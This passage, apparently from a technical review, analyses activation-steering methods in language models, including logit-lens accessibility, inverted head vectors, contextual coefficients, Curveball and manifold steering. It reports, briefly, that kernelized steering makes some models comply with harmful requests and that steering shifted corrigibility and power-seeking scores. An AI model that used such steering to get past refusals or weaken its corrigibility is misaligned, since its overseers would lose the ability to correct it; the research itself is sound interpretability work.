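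Billa's measure, *linear accessibility*, is the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first under the logit lens. To compare concepts fairly, he built families of prompts with two possible answers, about 22 prompts per answer and a common template. Across 24 such families, the rank correlation between peak accessibility and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in each of five models. Without these controls, across five families that varied in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. Part of the high correlation comes from concepts for which accessibility and the steering effect are both close to zero. Among families with an accessibility above 10%, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model.

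Billa defines three regimes by combining accessibility with the accuracy of the small nonlinear network. If neither the logit lens nor the network finds the concept, the layer does not yet represent it, and he expects no steering method to work there. If only the network finds it, he calls the concept nonlinearly encoded and expects difference in means to fail. If both find it, difference in means should work.

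The middle regime is consistent with both nonlinear encoding and a linear direction that is not yet aligned with the output matrix. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to train an ordinary linear probe (a linear classifier) on that layer's activations and test it on new prompts.

| Logit lens | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds it | Finds it | Finds it | A linear direction aligned with the output |
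| Fails | Finds it | Finds it | A linear direction not yet aligned with the output |
| Fails | Fails | Finds it | Nonlinear encoding, or a probe that works out the answer itself |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | No sign of the concept at this layer |

Billa's own results suggest misalignment rather than nonlinear encoding in at least some cases. A linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including the early layers, where steering had no effect. He also tried the tuned lens, which applies a learned linear correction before the output matrix. At layer 22, it raised accuracy on the geography questions from 26% to 70%. Geography had the largest gap between the logit lens and the nonlinear network, so a linear correction closed much of the gap that he attributes to nonlinear encoding. The tuned lens also identified layer 22 as the best place to steer for geography, while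 using the logit lens led to a layer with only 0.1% of the best effect. For the other four families, the logit lens led to better layers than the tuned lens did.

The nonlinear network may also compute answers that the model has not yet computed. It identified the next item in a sequence from the model's second layer, 18 layers before the logit lens did. The network has about 2.4 million weights of its own, so it could learn that Thursday follows Wednesday. A linear probe that succeeds at the first layer has a similar weakness, because it might rely on prompt words that tend to occur with an answer. A stricter test would train the probe in one context and apply it in another, because success would require a direction that both contexts share.

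Confirming a misalignment does not by itself explain why steering failed. If g·v is close to zero on every prompt, a different constant vector at the same layer might work, in which case the failure was an estimation error. Training a vector at that layer on the output would show whether such a vector exists.

The logit lens can also overestimate the effect of steering. For gender, it ranked the right pronoun first on half of the prompts, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa suggests that the starting probability of about 0.4 left little room for improvement. However, a small increase in a token's logit raises its probability p by p(1 − p) times as much, and this factor is 0.24 at p = 0.4, close to its maximum of 0.25. The starting probability is therefore a poor explanation, and the later layers probably responded weakly to the vector.

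### Steering without the output-aligned part

If steering worked only through alignment with the output matrix, removing the aligned part of the vector would end the effect. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested this prediction on models that choose which software tool to call. They averaged the activations from a few requests for each tool and steered with the difference between two tools' averages. Steering at the last layer of eight models switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of ordered pairs from a list of 15 tools.

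They then compared the steering vector with an *output direction*, built from the output weights of the tool names. Near the last layer, the output direction worked at least as well. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the steering vector switched more tool calls than the output direction did, and most of its effect remained after they removed the output-aligned part.

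The difference between layers follows from the chain rule. Let w be the difference between the two answers' rows of the output matrix, and let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the final activation with respect to the steered one. Ignoring the final normalisation, the readout is

g(h) = J(h)ᵀw.

At the last layer, J is the identity matrix and the readout equals w. In earlier layers, J depends on the prompt and can turn a direction perpendicular to w into one that the output matrix uses. A middle-layer vector may therefore steer the model even if no effect is visible through the logit lens. In Billa's experiments, tool choice responded to steering at the middle layer but factual concepts did not, so whether steering works depends on the concept as well as the layer.

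Some of the failures in the tool experiment happened simply because of where the constant vector was added. Steering at the last layer affects only the first token of the answer, and four of the tools have names that start with "get". A vector towards "get_news" therefore makes a token more likely that the model would write for "get_weather" anyway. These shared beginnings made at least 45 of the 210 pairs impossible to switch. Steering switched 72% to 99% of the remaining 165, depending on the model.

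### Subtracting the vector again at a later layer

Every layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so an added vector normally travels forward while the later layers respond to it. Some layers after the intervention, the activation is

h + v + r,

where h is now the unsteered activation at that later layer and r is everything the layers in between added in response to v. Subtracting v leaves h + r. If the effect survives, those layers have already turned the vector into something else that carries it forward. If it disappears, the remaining layers still depend on v itself.

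Shih and colleagues ran this test on seven vectors in each of two models, across four word tasks. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect until late in the network. Much of the effect began to survive the subtraction only at blocks 22–24 of 28 in Qwen and blocks 18–25 of 32 in Llama. Comparison vectors had begun to affect the answer well before then, so the effect's survival in late layers is not evidence of a new representation of the task. The result suggests that searches for contextual readout in these tasks should include the late layers. The test could mislead if the layers in between partly cancel v, because subtracting all of v would then overshoot and could remove the effect even though r was carrying some of it.

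They also gave other vectors the same length as the function vector and compared the scores:

| Vector | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| The prompt's own activation difference | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average activation difference from other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

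In Llama, only the task's own function vector worked. The average activation difference, which is a difference in means, failed on this task because of estimation error, since the function vector is also a constant vector and has the same length. In Qwen, several directions worked, including one for a different task. One possible reason is that they all increase the model's attention to the question, and the rest of the prompt determines which answer becomes more likely.

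In a further experiment, Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but varied which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Let Δ₀ be the vector's effect on the margin of label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and Δ₁ its effect on the same margin when label 1 is correct. The two effects split into

S = (Δ₀ − Δ₁)/2 and T = (Δ₀ + Δ₁)/2.

S measures the effect that follows the correct answer, and T measures the effect that stays with the label itself. A vector that represents "the correct answer" in general would have a positive S and a T near zero. The averages were S = −0.315 and T = −1.094 in Qwen, and S = −0.250 and T = 0.225 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the new assignment in 93% of pairs and Llama in 70%.

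Adding and subtracting these numbers gives the effects in each version of the prompt. In Llama, the effect on the margin of label 0 was about −0.03 when label 0 was correct and 0.48 when label 1 was. The same vectors therefore had different effects after the prompt's instructions changed, even though the answer words stayed the same, unlike in Shu's comparison. This fits contextual readout, but checking whether the encoding also stayed the same would require the activation differences under each assignment.

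The effect of an edit can depend on context as part of the model's normal computation. Shih and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the activation without changing the written token. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed the edited bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. The same edit had a different result when they changed the next move. An edit that raises the logit difference before one move should lower it before another, so a reversal is a steering failure only if the behaviour was meant to be the same in both contexts.

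### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

A direction can also have the wrong effect across prompts in general. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, steered individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They tested five concepts, such as truthfulness and wealth-seeking, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. For each head, they computed the difference in means between positive and negative examples and kept only the vectors that separated the two groups well.

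Some of these vectors consistently suppressed the concept when added and promoted it when subtracted. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 97% of the time, but the wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the vector's strength increased. For each combination of model and concept, Torop and colleagues used validation questions to select three inverted vectors and three regular ones. Many of the inverted vectors still had strongly reversed effects on the test questions.

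To tell inverted vectors from regular ones without generating text, they steered one head and measured the effect on later heads that also detect the concept. For each later head, they measured how steeply the activation moved towards or away from the concept as the steering strength rose, then averaged these slopes. They took the measurements at the last token of the question. The average was usually negative for inverted vectors and positive for regular ones, and its sign alone classified 81% of the 90 vectors correctly. The vectors had been chosen for their strong effects, so typical heads may be harder to classify.

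Torop and colleagues used this score to improve inference-time intervention, a method that steers many heads at once. Its first-order effect is a sum over heads,

α Σᵢ gᵢ(h) · vᵢ,

and inverted heads subtract from the total. Reversing the vectors with a negative score improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments. In Gemma, the standard method was supposed to reduce truthfulness but raised it from 0.71 to 0.75, and with the reversals it fell to 0.65. Weak steering with several heads can therefore result from strong effects that cancel.

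These results are good evidence that a concept's encoding and its readout can point in opposite directions. They are not evidence of contextual readout, because the inversion holds on average across prompts. Negating the vector gives another constant vector that works, so the error is a bias in the estimate. Evidence of contextual readout would be a head whose vector promotes the concept in one kind of prompt and suppresses it in another. Computing the score separately for different groups of prompts would be a simple way to look for such heads.

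### Letting the coefficient depend on the context

If the readout along a fixed direction changes from prompt to prompt, adjusting the coefficient should help. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, introduced a method, CLAS, that does this. It replaces h with

h + (c · h + c₀)d,

where d is a fixed steering direction, and c and c₀ are trained on example responses. Setting c to zero gives an ordinary constant coefficient. CLAS learns separate values for every layer.

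Hsu and colleagues tested it on 11 tasks and four models, with ten example responses per task. With difference-in-means directions, average accuracy was 1.6 to 13.2 percentage points higher than with a constant coefficient. With directions from a nonlinear classifier, the average gains were 7.6 to 21.4 points, but results varied greatly by task. Accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on step-by-step reasoning, but rose only 1.5 points on positive sentiment and fell almost 5 points on pompous vocabulary.

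This comparison changed several things at once. The constant coefficient was a single number for all layers, chosen by trying different values, whereas CLAS trained a coefficient for each layer on the example responses. Isolating the role of context would require training a constant coefficient for each layer in the same way, which amounts to fixing c at zero.

A larger problem is that CLAS also improves steering along random directions. With random Gaussian directions, constant coefficients achieved 23% to 36% accuracy and CLAS achieved 47% to 72%. These gains of 24 to 40 points were larger than those along the concept directions. The formula may explain them. The later layers receive (I + dcᵀ)h plus a constant, as if someone had edited the model's weights, so the trained vector c can pick out useful information in the activation and d only has to carry it to layers that respond to it. A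 gain from CLAS is therefore weak evidence that the model's own readout of the concept varies.

Steering with a constant coefficient sometimes fails because the target changes rather than the readout. Hsu and colleagues asked for a structured answer with negative text in one field and positive text in another. CLAS did both well, but no constant coefficient did. A constant coefficient would fail here even if the model encoded and read sentiment identically at every token, because the two fields must be steered in opposite directions.

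### Letting the direction depend on the context

*Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) lets the steering direction vary with the activation h, adding αu(h) instead of a fixed αv. Torop and colleagues say this approach treats reversed steering effects on individual inputs as failures of local concept geometry, an explanation close to nonlinear encoding. Interventions that follow a curved path also change direction along it.

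Contextual readout could also explain a gain from such a method, because training u(h) on the output moves it towards each prompt's readout g(h), whether or not the concept has a constant direction.

The planted examples can show where each kind of flexibility helps. Suppose all vectors have length 1. The constant vector is the average concept direction. For each prompt, the researcher may then choose either a coefficient of +1 or −1 or an entirely new direction. The last column adds δ(x), the natural concept change in that context.

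| Planted case | Constant vector | Coefficient of ±1 per prompt | Best direction per prompt | Adding δ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept fixed; readout reverses on 35% of prompts | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Concept and readout reverse together on 35% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Concept fixed; readout turns by 90° on 35% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Concept on three-quarters of a circle; readout follows it | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

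When the readout reverses sign, a flexible coefficient fully repairs steering, whether or not the encoding also reverses. When the readout rotates by 90°, the coefficient does not help and only a new direction works, even though the concept's own direction stays fixed. Adding δ(x) improves on the constant vector only in the two cases where the concept's own direction changes.

How a researcher trains a vector field also affects what its success shows. The researcher can train a nonlinear function, using only labelled activations, to score how strongly an activation expresses the concept, and then steer along the function's gradient. If the concept has the same direction everywhere and unrelated variation is similar across contexts, the gradient should also keep the same direction and steer no better than a constant vector. Better steering would therefore be evidence of nonlinear encoding,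 but not proof, because the gradient also depends on which unrelated features vary in each context, and later layers may happen to respond more strongly to the new direction.

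## Nonlinear interventions as a comparison

If the values of a concept lie on a curve in activation space, the direction that increases the concept depends on where the activation starts. An intervention that follows the curve should then work on prompts where the best constant vector fails. If the values lie on a straight line, both interventions should work equally well. Researchers can look for nonlinear encoding by steering the same prompts both ways and comparing the results.

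### How much a curve costs a constant vector

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, and we want to move every answer one day later. Each one-day step points 51 degrees away from the previous step. The seven steps lead back to the start, so they sum to zero. Their dot products with any constant steering vector therefore also sum to zero, so a vector that moves some days forward must move others backward.

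On an open curve, the failure is only partial. Let T(s) be the curve's direction, as a vector of length 1, at distance s from its start, and let L be the curve's total length. If the prompts are spread evenly along the curve, their average direction is

(1/L) ∫ T(s) ds = (end − start) / L.

The best constant vector points from the start of the curve to its end. With length 1, its average push along the curve is

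‖end − start‖ / L,

which is the straight distance divided by the length of the curve. An intervention that follows the curve has a push of 1 everywhere. For arcs of a circle, the values are:

| Total turn of the curve | Curve length ÷ straight distance | Average push of the best constant vector |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 90° | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 180° | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| 270° | 3.33 | 0.30 |

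The last row shows the circle from the planted faults. Over a quarter turn, a constant vector loses only 10% of its average effect, so a concept can be measurably curved and still respond well to ordinary steering. The calculation assumes that pushes are small and that later layers respond to movement along the curve.

Whether a constant vector can work also depends on the goal. No constant vector can move every day of the week forward, but one that pushes strongly towards Friday could make the model answer "Friday" from any starting day.

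### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, follow curves with polynomial kernel PCA. This version of PCA first adds products of activation entries as extra coordinates, so a pattern that is curved in the original space can become straight in the larger one. The kernel

k(x, y) = (x · y + γ)ᵖ, with p = 2 or 3,

gives dot products in the larger space without listing all its coordinates. The method has five steps.

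1. Record activations for positive and negative examples, apply kernel PCA, and keep 20 coordinates. Let φ(h) be the coordinates of activation h.
2. Average the coordinates of each class, and let z be the vector of length 1 that points from the negative average to the positive one.
3. At each generated token, take a straight step in the kernel space, from φ(h) to φ(h) + αz.
4. Convert the new coordinates back to an activation with an approximate inverse, ψ, which rebuilds it from the training activations.
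5. Add back the part of the original activation that the 20 coordinates missed, h − ψ(φ(h)).

Together, these steps replace h with

h + ψ(φ(h) + αz) − ψ(φ(h)).

With p = 1, the added term is practically the same for every h, so the method reduces to adding a constant vector. With higher degrees, the term varies with h. Suppose the only kernel coordinate is the square of one activation entry, and α = 1. An entry of 1 becomes √2, a change of 0.41, while an entry of 3 becomes √10, a change of 0.16. Equal steps in kernel space can therefore change the activation by different amounts, and they can also change it in different directions.

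Raval and colleagues tested the method on four behaviours and four traits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. They had a language model write about 2,000 to 4,900 questions per concept. The baseline was the difference in means, rescaled to length 1. For the behaviours, the table gives the largest increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. For the traits, it gives the increase in a score out of 100 that a language model assigned.

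| Concept | Phi, constant vector | Phi, Curveball | Llama, constant vector | Llama, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

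Curveball did better in seven of the eight behaviour comparisons. It did worse only on corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction) in Llama, although corrigibility was also the behaviour on which it gained most in Phi. On the traits, it did better in three comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one.

That gain is hard to attribute to curvature. If the formula above held for probabilities, a 44-fold difference would require a curve 44 times as long as the distance between its ends. A more likely explanation is that the constant vector was too weak on Phi's two-answer questions, although constant vectors had strong effects elsewhere in Phi, raising the trait scores by 61 to 90 points.

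Raval and colleagues also examined why Curveball works, mainly using the corrigibility data in Llama. They grouped the negative activations into clusters and computed a steering vector for each cluster. These local vectors pointed well away from the overall vector and formed clusters of their own. They take this as a sign that steering needs different directions in different regions of activation space.

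Answer letters could produce the same pattern. If the clusters sort activations by letter, the letter component ℓ will split the local vectors into two groups even when the behaviour component b is constant. Raval and colleagues found clearer clusters for the behaviours than for the traits, and only the behaviours have answer letters. Clustering the pairs separately for each letter would test this explanation.

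They also tested both methods on artificial data, with two classes on patches of a sphere. The methods did about equally well at low curvature, but the constant vector pushed points far off the surface at high curvature. Curveball came at least as close to the target class as the constant vector in 72.9% of all conditions. However, they raised the curvature by shrinking the sphere. The most curved sphere was 200 times smaller than the flattest, while the range of steering strengths stayed the same. A constant push would overshoot a small target more often than a large one, whatever its curvature. Scaling the strength with the radius would separate the effect of size from that of curvature.

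### Kernelized steering

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, use a kernel to score each activation, without converting it to new coordinates and back. The score is the activation's average similarity to the target examples minus its average similarity to the source examples:

Π(h) = (1/n_B) Σⱼ k(h, bⱼ) − (1/n_A) Σᵢ k(h, aᵢ),

where the bⱼ are target activations and the aᵢ are source activations. The method moves h in the direction that raises this score fastest, usually in a single step. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = x · y, that direction is exactly the difference in means. The default kernel is instead

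k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Nearby examples therefore have the most influence, and the direction changes from place to place.

Abdullaev and colleagues report that this method makes Gemma and Qwen models comply with harmful requests more often than a constant vector does, and Llama models about equally often. They illustrate its advantage with an example in which the source activations lie between two clusters of target activations. The difference in means points at the gap between the clusters, so no steering strength moves the activations into either one.

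An optimised constant vector could solve this example. If the source is at (0, 0) and the target clusters are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), the difference in means is (1, 0), which ends in the gap between the clusters. The constant vector (1, 1) moves source activations to the first cluster instead. If either cluster produces the behaviour, the difference in means failed because of bias in the estimate. A constant vector is inadequate only if some prompts need the first cluster and others need the second.

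The direction also varies when the encoding is perfectly linear. Suppose the source examples all lie at 0 and the target examples all lie at v, so the correct change is v everywhere. The method's direction at h is proportional to

k(h, v) v − (k(h, v) − k(h, 0)) h.

The second term is zero only if h is 0 or equally far from both groups. Otherwise, it usually turns the step away from v. Since the method itself makes the step's direction vary, that variation alone does not show that the model's encoding is curved.

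### Moving along a fitted curve

The clearest tests use concepts whose values have a known order. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Their other tasks used months, letters and people's ages.

1. Record the last token's activation at layer 28 for every question, and reduce it to 64 coordinates with ordinary PCA.
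2. Average the activations of all questions with the same right answer, which gives one point per day, month, letter or age.
3. Fit a smooth curve, called a cubic spline, through these points. Days and months have a closed curve, and letters and ages have an open one.
4. Give each point a coordinate along the curve. For days and months, this is the angle in the first two PCA directions. For letters and ages, it is the position in the sequence.
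5. To steer from one value to another, move the coordinate in small steps, find the matching points on the curve, and put their 64 coordinates into the activation.

The linear baseline moves in a straight line between the same two averages. Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 steps along each path and averaged the output probabilities over 16 questions. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, whereas probability jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Following the curve also kept the output probabilities about 2.6 to 3 times closer to those of the unsteered model.

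They then ran the test in reverse. They chose a sequence of ordinary outputs and optimised activations to produce it, starting from the straight line. The optimised path moved towards the fitted curve. The table shows how closely the optimised path and the straight line each fit the curve, where 1 is a perfect fit. It also shows the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along a second curve, fitted to the model's output probabilities.

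| Task | Values | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight distance | Fit of the optimised path | Fit of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

These results are good evidence that a straight path between two values misses the ones in between, but weaker evidence that the model uses a smooth curve. Suppose each letter had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. A curve fitted through the letters in alphabetical order would still pass through every letter, so steering along it would produce them in order. Distance along the curve would grow with the number of letters passed in both the activations and the outputs, so the two distances would correlate almost perfectly. Straight-line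 distances between activations would be the same for every pair of letters, so they would not predict distances in the outputs.

The jumps suggest that separate directions contribute. If the days lay on a flat circle and the readout were fixed and linear, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would still point between Tuesday and Wednesday. That midpoint is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are, so the probabilities would be flatter, but their peak would move through the days in order. Layer 28 of 32 is close to the output, where the model may already have separated the possible answers.

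If each letter had its own separate direction, "later in the alphabet" would still be encoded nonlinearly, since each step from one letter to the next would need a different vector. But a constant vector towards one letter could work well. To test whether the values lie on a smooth curve or have unrelated directions, a researcher could fit the curve with some values left out and check whether points in the gaps produce the missing values. A curve fitted through Monday and Wednesday should pass near Tuesday only if the days lie on a smooth curve.

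Linear steering, the baseline, was also at a disadvantage because it replaced each question's entire activation, which removed whatever else the question had contributed. Steering along the curve replaced only the 64 PCA coordinates and kept the rest. Restricting linear steering to the same 64 coordinates would remove this difference.

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to surfaces by giving the model long random walks between unrelated words arranged on a 5 × 5 grid. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the predicted position in one dimension and left the other almost unchanged. They also steered a small video model that predicts the position of a car on a hill. The straight path produced blurred cars, while the curved path moved the car smoothly. These video frames are better evidence than the video model's position probabilities, because the researchers calculated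 the probabilities from how close an activation was to points on the fitted curve, so paths along the curve were bound to score well.

None of these experiments applies one vector to many starting values. A direct test would add the same vector to each day's representation and count how many answers move forward. If the representations lie on a circle, some answers must move backward.

### A distribution with a known answer

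Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (*The Shape of Beliefs*, 2026) used a task where a successful intervention can be defined exactly. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. They varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with a standard deviation of 100, and found that the average activations lay on a curve.

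They then tried to move the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the spread at 100. For the constant vector, they added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. When the output reached a mean of 500, its spread was far too large. Moving along a spline through the average activations kept the spread much closer to 100.

They also tried directions from linear probes trained to recognise each mean. A constant vector between the probes for 300 and 700 also distorted the distribution. Moving gradually from one probe's direction to the next preserved the spread, but only for means between 300 and about 500, so a method that changes direction can also fail over part of the range.

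The distortion is surprising, because normal distributions with the same spread lie on a straight line in logit space. The log-probability of a number x is

−(x − μ)² / 2σ² + constant = μx/σ² − x²/2σ² + another constant,

where neither constant depends on x. Raising the mean by d adds dx/σ² to the logit of x, whatever the starting mean was. The ideal change in the logits is therefore the same vector every time. Averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 would give a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100.

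Sarfati and colleagues steered the last layer, which is followed only by a normalisation and the output matrix, so the straight path should have come close to averaging the logits. The extra spread probably arose because the model's outputs are not exactly normal. For example, averaging the logits widens the result if the model gives distant numbers more probability than a normal distribution would.

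A better constant vector may well exist, because the activation has 2,048 entries and there are 1,000 possible numbers. If the output matrix's rows for these numbers are linearly independent, some vector adds exactly dx/σ² to each number's logit. The final normalisation complicates this, because adding a vector also rescales the activation. Training a constant vector to shift the mean and preserve the spread would show whether the problem is curvature or the choice of vector, but Sarfati and colleagues did not report such a test.

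An even simpler baseline is the difference between the average activations for 500 and 300. Adding this vector to activations for 300 would centre them on the average for 500, so it should work well there. The spline also used the average for 500, since it passed through that point, while the original baseline used only the two ends. A harder test is whether adding the same vector to activations for 500 moves them to 700.

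### Other reasons a flexible method can win

Adapting steering strength to each activation can help even when the concept lies on a straight line. Suppose one activation has a concept value of 1, another has a value of 3, and both need to reach 4. A constant push of 2 moves the first to 3 and the second to 5. A method that pushes the first by 3 and the second by 1 brings both to 4 without changing direction.

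Curveball adapts its strength in this way. In Llama, Raval and colleagues correlated the length of Curveball's push with the distance between each activation and its positive partner. The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for the three behaviours on which Curveball did better (self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking) and −0.42 for corrigibility, on which it did worse. Adaptive strength could therefore plausibly explain at least some of the gains.

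To separate strength from direction, a researcher can let u(h) be the nonlinear method's push on activation h and compare four interventions:

| | Same direction for all prompts | Direction of u(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Same length for all prompts | Ordinary constant vector | Tests changing direction alone |
| Length of u(h) | Tests changing strength alone | Full nonlinear method |

If a concept is curved, the upper-right version should outperform the ordinary constant vector. Kernelized steering suits this test because it rescales every step to a chosen length. A changing direction can also help if the readout varies with context, as with the coefficients and directions discussed earlier.

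Another advantage of Curveball is that it can keep steered activations near normal ones. On the artificial spheres, its inverse was a weighted average of training activations, so the rebuilt point could not move beyond the data no matter how large α was. A constant vector has no such limit, but capping its strength or projecting the steered activation back towards normal ones would give it the same protection without following a curve.

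Flexible methods also have more parameters, and a map with enough freedom can send each training activation to its target even if the activations have no relevant structure. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that this is a general problem for explanations of neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025), which they cite, argues that unrestricted nonlinear maps can make almost any account of a network's internals appear to fit. Finding a nonlinear map that controls the output is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that map.

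Wurgaft and colleagues propose fitting the curve to naturally occurring activations as a safeguard. This rules out solutions that rely on strange activations, but not a curve through unrelated points. Fitting curves through the same averages in a random order would be a useful control. If the model arranges the values in sequence, the correct order should give a shorter and smoother curve than the random ones.

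### What a fair comparison needs

The nonlinear intervention and the linear baseline should use the same examples, be tuned equally thoroughly and move the activations equally far. The baseline should be an optimised constant vector. The researcher should also test both methods on kinds of prompts that were not used to fit either one, because a flexible method can learn the peculiarities of one prompt format.

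| Control | Raval and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues | Sarfati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal data | Yes, the same datasets | No, the curve uses the averages in between | No, the curve uses the averages in between |
| Equal tuning | No, Curveball has extra kernel settings | Strength needs no tuning, because the endpoints are fixed | Strength needs no tuning, because the target mean is fixed |
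| Equal displacement | No | Same endpoints, but the line replaces more of the activation | No |
| Optimised constant vector | No | No | No |
| Held-out contexts | New questions of the same kind | One template per task | One prompt format |

The lack of an optimised vector matters most, because without that comparison a nonlinear method's gain might only show that the difference in means was a poor estimate. On *AxBench*, trained constant vectors scored more than twice as high as averaged ones. Gains of the size that Raval and colleagues found in Llama could therefore disappear against a better linear baseline.

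Running the whole Curveball procedure with p = 1 would be another useful control, because it would remove only the nonlinearity and keep the 20 coordinates, the inverse map and the tuning.

### Predicting the gain from curvature

Much better evidence would come from measuring curvature first and using it to predict where the nonlinear method will help. Extra parameters or better tuning could improve results on every concept, but there is no obvious reason they would help most on the curved ones.

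The formula at the start of this section predicts that following a curve 1.11 times as long as the straight distance between its ends should improve the average effect by about 11%, and following one 3.33 times as long should more than triple it. For behaviours without an ordered set of values, such as refusal, a researcher can compute a separate vector in each context, rescale the vectors to length 1 and average them. The length of this average then replaces the ratio of straight distance to curve length. Both measurements need correction for sampling noise, which makes a straight path look jagged and identical directions look different.

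Raval and colleagues come closest to this test. They estimated curvature for the four behaviours by training autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. They divided the length of the shortest path through the learned space by the straight-line distance, and interpreted ratios well above 1 as evidence against a linear encoding.

However, their two distances are in different units. They measured the path by how far the reconstructed activation moves, but measured the straight distance in the compressed coordinates. If the autoencoder only shrinks a flat space by a factor of five, the ratio of path length to straight distance is 5 everywhere, even though the space has no curvature. They should have measured the straight distance between the two reconstructed activations.

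They also suggest checking in advance whether the length of Curveball's push correlates with the distance to the positive partner. This check correctly singles out corrigibility in Llama but otherwise predicts little about the size of the gain. Its rank correlation with the gain is 0.4 across the four behaviours and −0.2 across the four traits, though neither value means much with only four concepts in each group. The check also measures adaptive strength rather than curvature.

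A convincing study would need many more concepts. With eight, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, while with 36 behaviours, as in Braun's experiments, it would have to exceed only about 0.33. The researcher should measure curvature on separate data and fix the prediction before steering. The study should also use an optimised constant vector, because a poorly estimated one makes the nonlinear method's gain look larger. If noisy or biased estimates are more common for concepts with high measured curvature, the gain will correlate with curvature even if every concept has a single working direction.

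## Measuring whether steering leaves the range of normal activations

A steering vector can point in the right direction and still fail because the researcher adds it at too large a magnitude. The later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces. Adding a large vector can move an activation outside that range, or off-manifold, where training did not determine how those layers should respond.

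When steering pushes activations outside their normal range, the resulting damage can look like any of the three causes. If it cancels part of the intended effect on every prompt, the vector looks badly estimated. If a smaller displacement is enough to cause damage on some prompts, the effect reverses on those prompts first, as it would with contextual readout. An intervention that merely keeps activations near normal ones will outperform a constant vector, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence of nonlinear encoding.

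### How far the push moves the activation

Let h′ = h + αv be the steered activation, h̄ the mean of normal activations, Σ their covariance, and F the next few layers. Researchers use six measurements:

| Measurement | Definition | Value without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | ‖h′‖ / ‖h‖ | 1 |
| Cosine with the unsteered activation | (h′ · h) / (‖h′‖ ‖h‖) | 1 |
| Relative perturbation | ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖ | 0 |
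| Covariance-scaled distance | √((h′ − h̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − h̄)) | About the square root of the number of entries |
| Perturbation sensitivity | Average of ‖F(h′ + e) − F(h′)‖ / ‖e‖ over small random e | The same average at h |
| Naturalness energy | Average distance between the outputs along a steering path and normal outputs | Near 0 |

Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, report the norm ratio, cosine and relative perturbation for a network that plans a route through a set of points, one stop at a time. They trained linear probes to predict which points the network would visit several steps later. They then pushed the activations of later points on the network's second-best route in the probes' directions, which made the network more likely to take that route. The last column below is the cosine that a push of the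 same length would give if it were perpendicular to h.

| Strength | Norm ratio | Cosine | Relative perturbation | Cosine for a perpendicular push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.031 | 0.987 | 0.151 | 0.989 |
| 5 | 1.060 | 0.968 | 0.250 | 0.970 |
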